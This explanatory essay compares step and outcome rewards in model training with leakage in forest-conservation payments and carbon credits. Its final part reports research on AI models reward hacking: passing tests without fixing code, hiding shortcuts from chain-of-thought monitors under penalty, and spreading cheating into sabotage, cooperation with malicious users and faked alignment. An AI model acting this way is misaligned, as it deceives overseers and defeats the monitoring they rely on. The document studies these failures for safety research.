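A mathematician or a model can also write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, which a computer can check. The checker accepts the proof only if every line follows from the axioms and results already proved. A single pass or fail therefore covers every step, and two errors can't cancel out to give a pass. As far as correctness goes, it makes little difference whether the reward is for the steps or the result. Uesato and colleagues suggested in 2022 that outcome feedback suits tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and a proof checker comes much closer to that than a comparison of final answers.

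The checker tests only whether the proof establishes the formal statement, so a valid proof of a mistranslated problem still earns full reward. The model also learns little from failed proofs if they all score zero. A checker can help by reporting where a proof fails, which gives the trainer a kind of step label without needing an expert.

Labelling solutions to difficult mathematics problems takes a lot of expert time. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of how well graders find errors in solutions to advanced problems, took more than 500 hours of human work to label. Most of the labellers had advanced degrees in mathematics, and each label went through three rounds of review.

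*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends checking by program to tasks other than proof. Each basic operation declares its input and output types, and a program tests every step against that declaration, so nobody has to label steps and there is no learned grader to exploit. But the check is exhaustive only for a step's structure, so an operation that should return a number passes even if the number is wrong. The paper also cites work by Kamoi and colleagues, who use formal verification tools instead of people to train step graders.

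### Whether answers are harder to learn from

If a ten-step solution receives a single score, the learner can't see directly which steps earned it. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, this doesn't make outcome data much harder to learn from, as researchers had generally assumed it did.

In their model every step has a true reward, and outcome data record only the total:

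R = r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_H, a_H)

Here H is the number of steps, s is the situation at each step and a is the action taken there. The learner looks for step rewards whose totals match the recorded totals, then uses them as if someone had labelled every step. This is like estimating the price of each item in a shop from receipts that list the items but show only the total, which takes many receipts with different combinations of items.

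Suppose the learner then uses the estimated rewards to judge a new policy. With high probability, the error in its estimate of that policy's average reward is at most a constant times:

H^(3/2) × √(C · log(K/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of recorded attempts, K is the number of reward functions under consideration, and δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage and is the largest value, over all situations and actions, of how often the new policy takes an action in a situation divided by how often the policy that produced the data took it there. C is large if the new policy relies on actions that are rare in the data.

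Suppose a task has ten steps with two options at each, and the situation at a step doesn't depend on earlier choices. The old policy chose at random, and the new one always takes the first option. Each first option appears in half the data, so C is 2. All ten first options appear together only once in 1,024 attempts. A simpler analysis of outcome data would depend on that 1,024, which doubles with every extra step. Jia and colleagues proved that the analysis can depend on C instead, as it does for step data.

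"No harder" is only approximate. For a fixed error, the amount of data in Jia and colleagues' bound grows with the cube of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a task multiplies it by eight. The bound is an upper limit on how much outcome data is needed, and they leave open whether a better analysis could lower it.

The coverage condition is hard to meet for language models. If each token counts as a step, the situation is all the text so far, so two solutions that differ in their first word share no situations after that. C then becomes about as large as the figure for whole sequences, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge when discussing a related training method. Outcome data may still be no worse than step data, but the guarantee is weak for both. Their main theorem also covers only data collected in advance, whereas R1-Zero kept producing new solutions as it trained. They separately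 analyse step rewards estimated from predicted outcomes, a method more common in long tasks. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) derives an advantage for step labels in training graders, provided the steps in a chain are not redundant.

More basically, the theorem assumes that the outcome is the sum of the rewards a step labeller would have reported. When two errors cancel, as in the pencil problem, the answer check gives full marks even though a labeller would have marked the errors, and the labeller's verdict can't be recovered from that score. Jia and colleagues' result therefore applies to scores that lose detail about individual steps, but not to scores that distort their total.

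### Shortcuts that earn the same reward

*The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from distortion and supposes that the training problems contain some cue, such as a familiar phrase, that predicts the reward as well as real reasoning does and is much easier to learn. Training then favours the cue. More problems of the same kind don't help, because the cue works on those too. On new problems the average error is at least (1 − η) · δ, where η is the share of problem types on which the cue still works and δ is the smallest average error on the rest. If the cue works on 70 per cent of types, the error can't fall below 0.3δ however many problems the model trains on. Step rewards keep the model from relying on the cue, as long as the cue can't produce valid steps.

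That conclusion follows largely from the assumption. If the cue failed on one training problem in ten, the model could earn more reward by learning to reason about those problems, and the argument would be weaker. Chen and colleagues also assume that the cue is much easier to learn, but acknowledge that this won't always be true.

Their experiment used 472 problems from MATH, each in an ordinary version and a version with a changed rule. One changed rule puts addition before multiplication, so that 2 + 3 × 4 equals 20 instead of 14. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with outcome rewards got 79.2 per cent of the ordinary problems right and 43.6 per cent of the changed ones. With step supervision, the same model got 81.1 and 73.4 per cent. Across three models, accuracy was 24 to 36 percentage points lower on the changed problems with outcome rewards, and 8 to 11 points lower with step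 supervision.

As in 2022, the two methods look nearly the same when judged by answers to ordinary problems, but differ on a separate test. But Chen and colleagues give few details of how they trained the step-supervised models. If the step grader rewarded following changed rules, those models had practice that the others lacked, and the smaller drop would come from the content of their training. The shortcut was to use the usual order of operations, which the models had learned before any of this training. Outcome rewards on ordinary problems did not discourage that habit.

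This doesn't contradict Jia and colleagues' theorem. The training data include hardly any problems with a changed rule, so the theorem's coverage condition fails for them, and it gives little assurance about either kind of reward.

### Mixing the two rewards

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, varied the reward while keeping the model, problems and training settings the same. They trained a small, 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K. The outcome reward was 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise. The step reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty if the model's solution was more than one and a half times as long as the reference. They also tried three mixtures of the two rewards.

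| Reward | Correct answers (%) | Logically sound working (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.7 | 22 |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1 | 60 |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.4 | not reported |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3 | not reported |
| Answer only | 53.8 | 40 |
| No training | 33.1 | 56 |

Rewarding steps gave accuracy ten points higher than rewarding answers across all 1,319 test questions, a gap too large to be explained by which questions were in the test. Palandye and colleagues attribute it to the richer feedback from step rewards. Their model wrote five solutions per question during training. If it solves a question one time in ten, all five solutions fail 59 per cent of the time. The model then learns nothing from the outcome reward, while step rewards can still be higher for better failed solutions. Stronger models fail less often on school problems, so the advantage may well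 shrink for them.

According to the paper's abstract, step rewards led to more valid working. In its table, however, the working was sound in 22 per cent of cases for the model trained on steps alone and 40 per cent for the model trained on answers alone, or about 10 and 18 questions from a sample of 45. The model trained on steps alone wrote long solutions that repeated steps and contradicted themselves. Its reward was for matching the reference solution rather than for sound steps, so a correct solution by a different route could lose marks. That makes the reward more like a prescribed mowing date than the human labels of 2022 were.

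The best mixture for reasoning gave the answer a weight of only 10 per cent. Reversing the weights produced the lowest accuracy of any trained model, below that of the model rewarded for answers alone. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two rewards conflicted, but they did not test this explanation.

Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, also found that adding rewards can do serious harm. They had a language model write 50 extra reward functions for GSM8K, each a short program that ran alongside fixed rewards for format and answer. The best combination raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.609 to 0.795. Five extra rewards drawn at random cut it to 0.047. Their search ranked the rewards on the same test questions they used for the final scores, so the gain is probably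 somewhat overstated, but this can't explain the drop to 0.047.

### Learning to find errors from verdicts alone

The 2022 finding that a grader can learn to check steps from answers alone has held up in a much stronger form. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) trained a grader to read a solution, reason about it in writing, label each step as right or wrong, and then judge the whole. The grader was rewarded only when its final verdict was correct, with no direct reward for the step labels.

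The step labels improved anyway. On ProcessBench, where a grader must find the first wrong step or report that there is none, a 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 60.3 to 85.2 after training on about 3,200 solutions. A 7-billion-parameter grader trained on the 800,000 human step labels from 2023 scored 56.5. That comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because the older grader used an earlier base model and gave scores without written reasoning. In a closer comparison, two older methods that also learn from outcomes scored below 30 with a similar base model and the same number of solutions.

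Fan and colleagues explain the result with a lower bound on how much the grader's written reasoning reveals about which steps are correct:

information about steps ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P) − H(D | Y, R)

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the verdict D before the grader reasons, given its first reading R of the solution. The second is the uncertainty implied by the grader's final error rate P. The third is the uncertainty about the verdict that would remain if all the correct step labels Y were known. Suppose the verdict starts as a coin toss, so the first term is one bit. If the trained grader is wrong 11 per cent of the time, the second term is about 0.5 bits. If the third term is 0.2 bits, the written reasoning must contain at least 0.3 bits of information about the steps.

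The bound also implies that the method should fail in two cases. If the grader can guess the verdict from how a solution looks, the first term is small and the grader need not check the steps. If good steps often end in failure, or bad ones in success, the third term is large. That term is small in mathematics because the steps nearly determine the answer. Steps and outcomes are less closely linked in tasks where a model searches the web or uses other tools, and Fan and colleagues found smaller gains there. The same 4-billion-parameter model improved only from 43.7 to 49.1 per cent at finding the first error in such tasks, and an 8-billion-parameter model got slightly worse on one of the four sets.

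## Forest contracts in Mexico and Uganda: clearing moved outside the contract

Forest contracts often cover only part of an owner's land and leave the owner free to clear the rest. Mexico's national programme works this way, as did the standard contract in Izquierdo-Tort and colleagues' trial in Chiapas. A mathematics grader, by contrast, has access to the whole solution even if it scores only the last line.

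They give the example of an owner with 20 hectares of forest who plans to clear four. She can enrol the other 16, be paid for them and still clear the four. The payment then saves no forest, even though she has kept to the contract.

Nothing has leaked in this example, since she would have cleared the same four hectares without a contract. Leakage would require her to clear land she would otherwise have kept. The payment is all windfall, as most of the extra Swiss money was. Windfall and leakage both arise because the contract covers only part of her forest.

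### When owners must enrol everything

Izquierdo-Tort and colleagues tested a simple remedy, requiring owners to enrol all their forest or none of it. The 64 participants came from five farming communities and owned an average of 42 hectares each, including 19 of forest. All had applied in 2021 to the national programme, which turned them down for lack of funds. The researchers randomly offered 33 the standard contract, covering the parcels in their applications, and the other 31 a contract covering all their forest. Both contracts paid the same rate per hectare and had the same penalty for clearing.

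The applications recorded which parcels each owner had wanted to enrol, so the researchers could analyse those parcels separately from the rest. Owners had left out about half of their forest. In the table, the clearing figures for full enrolment are the standard group's average minus the estimated effect of the new contract.

| | Standard contract | All forest enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing on parcels owners wanted to enrol (%) | 1.9 | 1.5 |
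| Clearing on parcels owners wanted to leave out (%) | 28.8 | 15.3 |
| Clearing on all forest (%) | 14.2 | 8.5 |
| Owners who complied | 30 of 33 | 22 of 31 |
| Cost per hectare saved (US$) | 2,143 | 448 |

The researchers calculated that owners cleared 41 per cent less forest under full enrolment. Almost all of the difference came from parcels that owners had wanted to leave out. The parcels they had wanted to enrol were unlikely to be cleared under either contract.

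Compliance fell from 91 to 71 per cent because the new contract was harder to keep. Under the standard contract, an owner could clear every parcel she had left out and still comply. Full enrolment would pay the owner in the example about $1,000 to leave all 20 hectares alone. She gains from this only if clearing the four she had planned to clear would earn her less than $1,000, or $250 a hectare. Some owners will clear instead and count as failures, but the payer owes them nothing. Those who comply give up clearing they had planned. A compliance rate measures how often owners kept the terms, regardless of how much they gave up to do so.

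Izquierdo-Tort and colleagues offered every owner a contract, so they had no group without one and had to base their cost figures on an assumption about how much forest the standard contract saves. They used an estimate from earlier research that it saves 2.2 per cent of enrolled forest a year, or about 1.1 per cent of all the owners' forest. On that basis, the standard contract saved 7.3 hectares and full enrolment saved 65.8. If the standard contract saved twice as much as they assumed, it would cost about $1,070 per hectare saved and full enrolment about $390, and the advantage of full enrolment would shrink from 4.8 times to 2.8. They consider their assumption generous to the standard contract because it leaves out any clearing that moved to land outside the contract.

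In the year before the trial, owners in the full-enrolment group had already cleared less of the forest they wanted to leave out (18.6 per cent) than owners in the standard group (27.9 per cent). The main results hold when the researchers adjust for this difference, but with only 64 owners the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

The 41 per cent figure also depends heavily on the larger owners, because it comes from an analysis that gives every patch of forest equal weight. When every owner counts equally, the difference in clearing is 3.9 percentage points and could be due to chance. Owners with more forest than the median cleared 8.2 percentage points less under full enrolment, while those with less forest showed no reduction.

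The contracts lasted only a year, and Izquierdo-Tort and colleagues think owners might be less willing to keep all their forest for the five years the national programme requires. Their team also mapped each owner's plots by walking round them, and was stricter than the national programme, which can still pay part of the money after a breach. They doubt that a national programme could easily do the same.

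### Looking for the missing trees in Uganda

The idea of full enrolment came from an earlier trial in western Uganda, which Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues (2017) reported in *Cash for carbon*. A conservation charity offered 70,000 shillings (US$28) a hectare each year for two years to forest owners in 60 randomly chosen villages if they left their trees standing. Another 61 villages served as controls. Owners who joined had to enrol all their primary forest, and the charity's monitors visited every month or two to look for fresh stumps.

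Satellite images recorded tree cover before the programme and about a year and a half into it. Cover fell by 9.1 per cent in the control villages and by 4.2 per cent in the programme villages. The effect is large given that only 32 per cent of eligible owners enrolled. Most of the others hadn't heard of the programme, didn't know what it was about or had trouble signing up. Some feared that the contract was a trick to take their land.

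Poor publicity may have helped limit payments to owners who would have kept their trees anyway. Judging by their land and circumstances before the programme, owners who enrolled were no less likely to clear trees than those who didn't. Jayachandran and colleagues calculated that if the 32 per cent who enrolled had been the owners least likely to clear, the programme would have saved no trees, even though every enrolled owner would have complied and been paid.

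The images covered whole villages, so the 4.2 per cent already includes any trees that owners cut outside their enrolled forest. It also includes trees cut under a private deal, in which one owner enrols and both do their cutting on the other's land. An earlier version, *Cash for Carbon* (Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues, 2016), describes a further check. From the land around owners' homes, the researchers predicted that the programme would save about 4.1 hectares of tree cover per village. If owners had moved their cutting elsewhere in the village, the village-wide saving would have been smaller than that, but it was 4.9 hectares. (The published estimate, from a revised analysis, is 5.5.)

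There was no sign that owners took trees illegally from government forest reserves. If they had, the programme would have appeared to save more trees in villages near a reserve than in other villages. There was also no sign that timber dealers who could no longer buy in programme villages went to control villages nearby. Control villages close to the programme lost no more trees than distant ones, and their owners reported no more visits from dealers than owners in programme villages.

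These checks could still miss clearing spread thinly over a wide area. Timber and charcoal from the area go to national markets. If dealers bought a little more in every control village, near or far, the comparison by distance would not reveal it, and the programme would look more effective than it was. The images would not show extra clearing in other parts of Uganda. Jayachandran and colleagues thought that a small programme was unlikely to affect national markets much, but that a larger one might.

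The estimates are also imprecise. The published figures give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.3 to 10.7 hectares for the saving per village, so the study could have missed some leakage within villages. Jayachandran and colleagues reduced the saving by 10 per cent when they calculated the programme's value, to allow for undetected local leakage.

Owners can also postpone clearing until the contract ends. The final images were taken before the last payments, when owners still had a reason to wait. Jayachandran and colleagues had no data on what owners did afterwards, so they calculated the programme's value under different assumptions. The benefit from delayed emissions would be 2.4 times the cost if owners cleared 50 per cent faster than usual until they had caught up, 0.8 times if they caught up at once, and 14.8 times if they returned to their normal rate and never caught up.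 The estimated value therefore depends far more on what owners did after the programme than on the 10 per cent allowance for local leakage.

The contract also affected people who hadn't signed it. Owners patrolled their land more and let fewer neighbours gather firewood, although the contract allowed people to collect fallen wood. Poorer households often depend on that access, so the programme may have left some of them worse off.

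### Payments that financed more clearing

*Forest Conservation and Slippage* (Alix-Garcia, Shapiro and Sims, 2012) looked for leakage in Mexico's national programme. It compared properties that joined in 2004 with similar ones whose owners had applied unsuccessfully or joined in 2006. Over three years, the programme cut clearing on enrolled land by about half, from an expected 2.4 per cent of the area to 1.2 per cent. Most of the enrolled land would have stayed forested without payment.

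Much of this land belonged to communities that had enrolled only part of their common land. Alix-Garcia and colleagues compared the unenrolled land in those communities with equivalent land in similar communities outside the programme. On average, extra clearing on the unenrolled land offset only about 4 per cent of the forest saved.

The effect on the remaining common land varied with poverty. Clearing there rose by 0.9 to 1.8 percentage points in the poorest areas and fell by 1.2 to 1.8 points in the least poor. Even a small increase matters because communities had enrolled about 800 hectares on average and left out about 7,000. Saving 1.2 per cent of the enrolled land keeps about 10 hectares of forest, while losing an extra 0.9 per cent of the other land destroys about 63. In the poorest quarter of communities, the programme increased clearing overall.

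Alix-Garcia and colleagues suggest that the payments may explain this. A poor farmer who can't borrow may have land to clear but no money for seed and fertiliser, and a conservation payment provides that money. They found more leakage in districts without a commercial bank, which fits this explanation. They treat the evidence as only suggestive, since farmers also borrow from other lenders and districts without banks differ in other ways.

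A model in training has no obvious counterpart to this cause of leakage, since it can't spend a reward on something else.

### Leakage through prices

A conservation payment can also lead to clearing by people with no connection to the contract. If enough owners stop turning forest into farmland, food becomes scarcer and its price rises, which gives other farmers a reason to clear more. Payments can also raise local incomes, which increases demand for food that takes a lot of land to produce. Both effects should be easiest to see where poor roads keep markets small and local.

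Alix-Garcia and colleagues therefore compared clearing on unenrolled land in areas with high and low enrolment, using road density to judge how isolated each market was. The results were consistent with leakage through prices but not conclusive, because areas where many owners enrol may differ from other areas in ways that also affect clearing.

Globus-Harris and Karney (2026) follow such effects through a whole economy in *General Equilibrium Effects of Carbon Offsets*. A carbon offset is a payment for cutting emissions that the buyer can count against emissions elsewhere. In their model, offsets reward producers of a clean input, such as wind power, that competes with a dirty one, such as power from fossil fuels. The usual accounting assumes that each additional unit of wind power replaces a unit of fossil power. The model instead allows all prices and production to adjust, and the two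 results give a measure of the error:

Δ = (actual change in emissions ÷ credited change in emissions) − 1

A value of zero means the credits are accurate, and −0.2 means the actual cut in emissions is 20 per cent smaller than the credited one. A value below −1 means emissions have risen.

Globus-Harris and Karney illustrate the model with figures based on American electricity. In one example, power companies can easily replace fossil power with wind, and Δ is −0.23. If replacing it is hard and all else is equal, Δ is −1.49, so emissions rise by about half the amount that the credits record as a cut. They rise because the payment makes energy cheaper, so the rest of the economy uses more of it, and some of the extra comes from fossil fuels. Every project in the example would still pass the usual test of additionality.

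Credits can also understate the benefit. The usual accounting gives no credit to a wind farm that its owner would have built anyway, but the owner may still run it for more hours when the offset price goes up. These figures don't apply to forests, but they show that a payer can choose only additional projects and still be wrong about the total effect, because some of that effect reaches people outside the projects through prices.

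### Credits for clearing that never happened

The Mexican and Ugandan trials paid for each hectare left standing. A forest carbon credit represents a tonne of carbon dioxide that would otherwise have entered the atmosphere, so someone has to estimate how much forest would have disappeared without the project. This forecast is the baseline. In simplified form:

credits = (forecast clearing − measured clearing) × carbon dioxide per hectare − deduction for leakage

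Satellites can measure how much forest is cleared during a programme, but nobody can observe how much would have been cleared without it. Suppose a developer had sold credits for the Ugandan programme based on a forecast that the villages would otherwise lose 15 per cent of their tree cover. They lost 4.2 per cent, so the credits would cover a saving of 10.8 percentage points. The control villages lost 9.1 per cent, which puts the real saving at 4.9 points. The developer would have sold more than twice as many credits as the real saving justified, even with tree cover measured correctly.

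Developers who write their own forecasts therefore have a reason to predict more forest loss. The consequences are also worse than those of a windfall in a farm scheme, which only wastes government money. A company that buys a credit for a reduction that never happened may emit another tonne of carbon dioxide because of it.

Thales West and colleagues tested these forecasts in a 2023 paper in *Science*. They used clearing in similar areas without a project to estimate how much to expect at 26 project sites in six countries, and found that most projects had not significantly reduced clearing. Developers of the 18 projects with enough published information had expected to generate about 89 million credits by 2020. West and colleagues could attribute only 5.4 million of those, or 6 per cent, to forest that the projects had saved.

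Edward Mitchard and colleagues, some of whom worked for a company that maps forests for carbon projects, published a rebuttal the same year. They argued that West and colleagues had used unsuitable forest data, matched the projects with the wrong areas and made calculation errors, all of which made the projects look less effective. The dispute is hard to resolve because both sides have to estimate what would have happened without the projects. The Ugandan trial largely avoids this problem because a public lottery chose the comparison villages. Verra, the largest certifier of forest credits, also disputed West and colleagues' findings, but later in 2023 it introduced a method that gives each project a share of a regional forecast and no longer lets developers write their own.

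Some wind projects have this problem too. Globus-Harris and Karney cite Calel and colleagues (2025), who found that at least 52 per cent of the Indian wind projects they examined would have gone ahead without the money from credits.

### What a contract covers and what it pays for

Both contracts in the Mexican trial paid for standing trees at the same rate, but owners cleared less under the one that covered more of their land. None of these studies compared payment for actions with payment for results, so they can't show whether that choice also affects leakage.

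Switching between paying for actions and paying for outcomes probably wouldn't be enough to stop clearing from moving outside the contract. A farmer paid for the flowers in one field can neglect the next, just as a farmer paid to delay mowing one meadow can mow another early. But the choice may affect how much land a payer can afford to check. Satellites can measure tree cover across a whole village, while checking how people manage the land usually takes visits. Even a payer who could check a whole country would miss clearing that moved abroad because of price changes.

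A direct test would compare narrow and wide coverage under each kind of payment. Researchers could run the same test on a model by separately varying how much of its conduct the grader covers and whether the grader scores steps or outcomes. If leakage depends mainly on coverage, a penalty that applies only to the model's written reasoning should not stop the unwanted conduct elsewhere under either kind of reward.

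## Penalties on a model's written reasoning: shortcuts that go unmentioned

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, as DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to do. Researchers call this text the chain of thought. Developers read it, or have another model called a monitor read it, because it can reveal conduct that is hard to spot in the finished work. For example, a model asked to repair a program may pass the tests without repairing anything. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that a model that cheats this way often writes something as plain as "Let's hack" first. A monitor that reads the reasoning can therefore catch cheating that one that sees only actions would miss.

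Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why the reasoning might be informative. The first is that hard tasks require the model to write its reasoning down. Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, which puts each token through a fixed number of layers. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only through the text the model writes, so a long chain of dependent steps has to pass through that text. The second reason is that the model often writes its reasoning down out of habit on easier tasks, though it could do them just as well without writing it.

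Ordinary outcome reward doesn't penalise anything in a model's written reasoning. As OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* explains, training searches for whatever reasoning helps to produce a high-scoring answer, and a plan to cheat can stay in the text if it helps. Even so, models don't always write down their reasons for cheating. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by Thaman that the reasoning included an explicit rationale in 72 per cent of reward hacking episodes, which leaves 28 per cent without one.

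### What Google's percentages measure

In October 2026 Google described a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give it as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write there. The run was small and not part of any production model. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Its percentages have different bases:

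| Change during training | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Up 26% | Features of the model's solutions that go with reward hacking, relative to their level at the start |
| Down 61% | Hacking-related terms, relative to their frequency at the start |
| From 11.2% to 36.4% | Reward hacks that the model didn't mention, as a share of all its reward hacks at the time |

Reading the 61 per cent as a fall in the number of shortcuts the model admitted to leads to the wrong conclusion about the total number it took. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and mentioned 89 of them. A fall of 61 per cent would leave about 35 mentioned. If those were 63.6 per cent of the total, the model would be taking only about 54 shortcuts, and the penalty would look like a partial success.

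But the 61 per cent is based on word counts, so the 26 per cent rise in suspicious features of the solutions is a better guide to the total number of shortcuts. If shortcuts rose in proportion, the 100 became 126, of which the model mentioned about 80 and left about 46 unmentioned. In that case, admitted shortcuts fell by only a tenth, while unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. Hacking terms could still have fallen much more, because the model could use fewer of them each time it mentioned a shortcut. The features are only signs of hacking, so 126 is a rough figure, but shortcuts probably became more common.

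Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused their decline in the first run. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused any extra shortcuts. A shortcut that earns reward tends to spread during training anyway, so the 26 per cent rise might have happened without the penalty. Testing that would require comparing how often the model took shortcuts in each run.

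### When OpenAI added the penalty on purpose

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had deliberately tested such a penalty and published the results in March 2025. They used another model, GPT-4o, to monitor the reasoning of a model in training, and it was good at spotting plans to cheat. They then lowered the reward whenever the monitor found such a plan. According to Futurism's *Preeminent Prevaricators*, the model still learned to reward hack, but the monitor could no longer detect it from the reasoning.

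OpenAI found that the penalty slightly improved the model's capabilities, as BGR reports, but judged that this might not be worth the loss of an effective monitor. It advised developers to avoid strong pressure on reasoning until researchers understand it better.

Google's accident had a similar effect to OpenAI's experiment, but only a partial one, since Google's model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end of its run.

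### How the penalty reaches the code

The reward in such a run has two parts. In simplified form:

R = T(y) − λ · F(z)

Here y is the code the model submits and z is the reasoning it wrote beforehand. T is 1 if the code passes the tests and 0 if not. F is 1 if the monitor flags the reasoning, and λ is the size of the penalty. The penalty doesn't depend on the code, so it can change the code only if flagged reasoning and bad code tend to occur together in the samples.

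Suppose the model makes four attempts at a task where a shortcut can pass the tests, and the penalty is 1. As before, training favours attempts that score above the average.

| Attempt | Reward without penalty | Above or below average | Reward with penalty | Above or below average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work, fails the tests | 0 | −0.75 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 1 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
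| Shortcut, mentioned | 1 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 | +0.25 | 1 | +0.75 |

Training favours all three shortcuts equally without the penalty, but adding the penalty makes it favour only the unmentioned one, and three times as strongly as before.

If the last attempt is instead honest work that passes, the rewards with the penalty are the same, but the +0.75 goes to the honest attempt, and the penalty has improved the model's conduct. The penalty's effect in practice therefore depends on which attempts the model produces. If the model can't carry out a shortcut without first writing out the plan, unmentioned shortcuts will be rare and the penalty will mostly suppress the shortcut itself. But if the model mentions shortcuts only out of habit, training can remove the mention and leave the shortcut in place.

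### Accidents with no measured harm

Like Google, Anthropic has graded reasoning by mistake. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* (chain of thought) reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning to the reward function in about 8 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same technical error affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had also exposed the reasoning in fewer than one in 10,000 of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training.

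Showing a model's reasoning to a grader matters only if it changes the score. One reader of the post doubted that it had changed any scores, because the affected tasks were in computer use, office work and science, where the grader should check only whether the model finished the job. Another replied that a grader told to check for completion would still naturally mark down a stated intention to cheat.

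The post proposes altering the reasoning in a random sample of episodes, while keeping everything else the same, to see whether the score changes. It also suggests inspecting 100 random samples of what the grader receives. With 8 per cent of episodes exposed, this check would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of missing the problem entirely. It would have about a 1 per cent chance of detecting the smaller error.

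OpenAI also discovered that some of its graders had seen the reasoning of models in training, and it checked whether this had done any harm. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's findings. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and a general measure of how well monitors could read the models stayed fairly constant. The reviewer thought this removed about 80 per cent of the concern about the accident.

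The remaining concern is that the penalties might have taught the model to leave out rare admissions while the general measure stayed the same. OpenAI used the affected grader in 1.5 per cent of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model admitted to a seriously harmful goal in one in a thousand of those and lost reward each time, that would be 15 attempts per million in the whole run (the review's own figure is ten times too high). Training runs are now so large that even a small share can amount to a lot of training. The reviewer put the chance that the accident had suppressed something of this kind at about 3 per cent.

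These cases don't contradict Google's. Google's penalty targeted shortcuts, so it applied to exactly the passages that mentioned them. The OpenAI graders, by contrast, had access to the reasoning but seem to have made little use of it.

### Shortcuts that spread to other tasks

The unmentioned shortcuts in Google's run were still shortcuts on the training tasks. Learning to cheat on one kind of task can also change a model's behaviour on others, because the same parameters produce all of its behaviour.

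In a November 2025 study, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic used for its real models. The model learned to cheat on them. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, as *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* summarises. It cooperated with malicious users, attempted sabotage, and pretended to share its developers' aims.

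Anthropic first tried ordinary safety training, in which people or models rate answers to chat-style questions. The model then behaved well in chat, but the misconduct continued when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools. Three remedies did work:

- stopping the model from cheating in the first place
- giving safety training on a wider variety of tasks
- telling the model during training that the shortcut was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting

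Permitting the shortcut in the instructions sounds perverse, and the model still learned to take it. This remedy probably helps because training reinforces more than the act itself. A model rewarded for taking a forbidden shortcut also becomes more likely to disregard instructions in general. If the instructions permit the shortcut, taking it isn't disobedience, so there is less misconduct to generalise.

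In 2026, Sid Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four openly available models on programming contest problems. All four learned to cheat, but broader misconduct appeared in only some models and some runs. The institute has also found in its own evaluations that how much a model cheats depends substantially on training methods, not on capability alone.

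Narrower generalisation is easier to produce. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* describes a model trained on examples of cheating that caused only minor harm. Its rate of successful cheating on tasks where cheating caused serious harm rose from 28 to 78 per cent. Training only on tasks with no oversight raised the rate of successful cheating that required evading oversight from 23 to 50 per cent. All the tasks were artificial and had a similar structure, which probably made it easier for the cheating to generalise. The model learned by imitating examples, so these figures don't show how quickly cheating would generalise if the model were trained with rewards.

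Spread differs from leakage because the behavior doesn't move from one place to another. A farmer who mows a second meadow early is making up for hay lost on the first, but a model that cheats on a new task isn't making up for anything, and it may cheat more on both tasks. Stopping the cheating on the original task can therefore reduce it elsewhere, whereas a payer worried about leakage would expect it to increase.

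### Where feedback on reasoning helps

In mathematics, feedback on steps has often improved the reasoning, as it did in Chen and colleagues' test with changed rules. If a model writes "42 ÷ 6 = 8", that line is the mistake, and removing it removes the error as long as the answer still depends on the written steps. In the coding cases, "Let's hack" describes something that happens in the code, and a model can drop the line without changing the code. Feedback on reasoning should therefore help more when the grader marks the work itself than when it marks a description of the work.

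Korbak and colleagues think it plausible, though far from clear, that grading the reasoning could make models substantially safer. It might also let developers supervise tasks whose results are hard to judge. Korbak and colleagues would accept a small loss of monitorability for a dramatic improvement in alignment, and they warn that a firm commitment never to influence the reasoning through training could rule out such methods.

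Such a commitment would also be hard to keep in full, because pressure reaches the reasoning indirectly. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to look good can make the reasoning look good too. People who rate answers may also see the reasoning, and a grader trained on their ratings can reflect their preferences about it, even when the grader is given only the answers. If developers monitor the reasoning without grading it and fix each loophole they find, the ones that remain are more likely to be those that models exploit without mentioning them.

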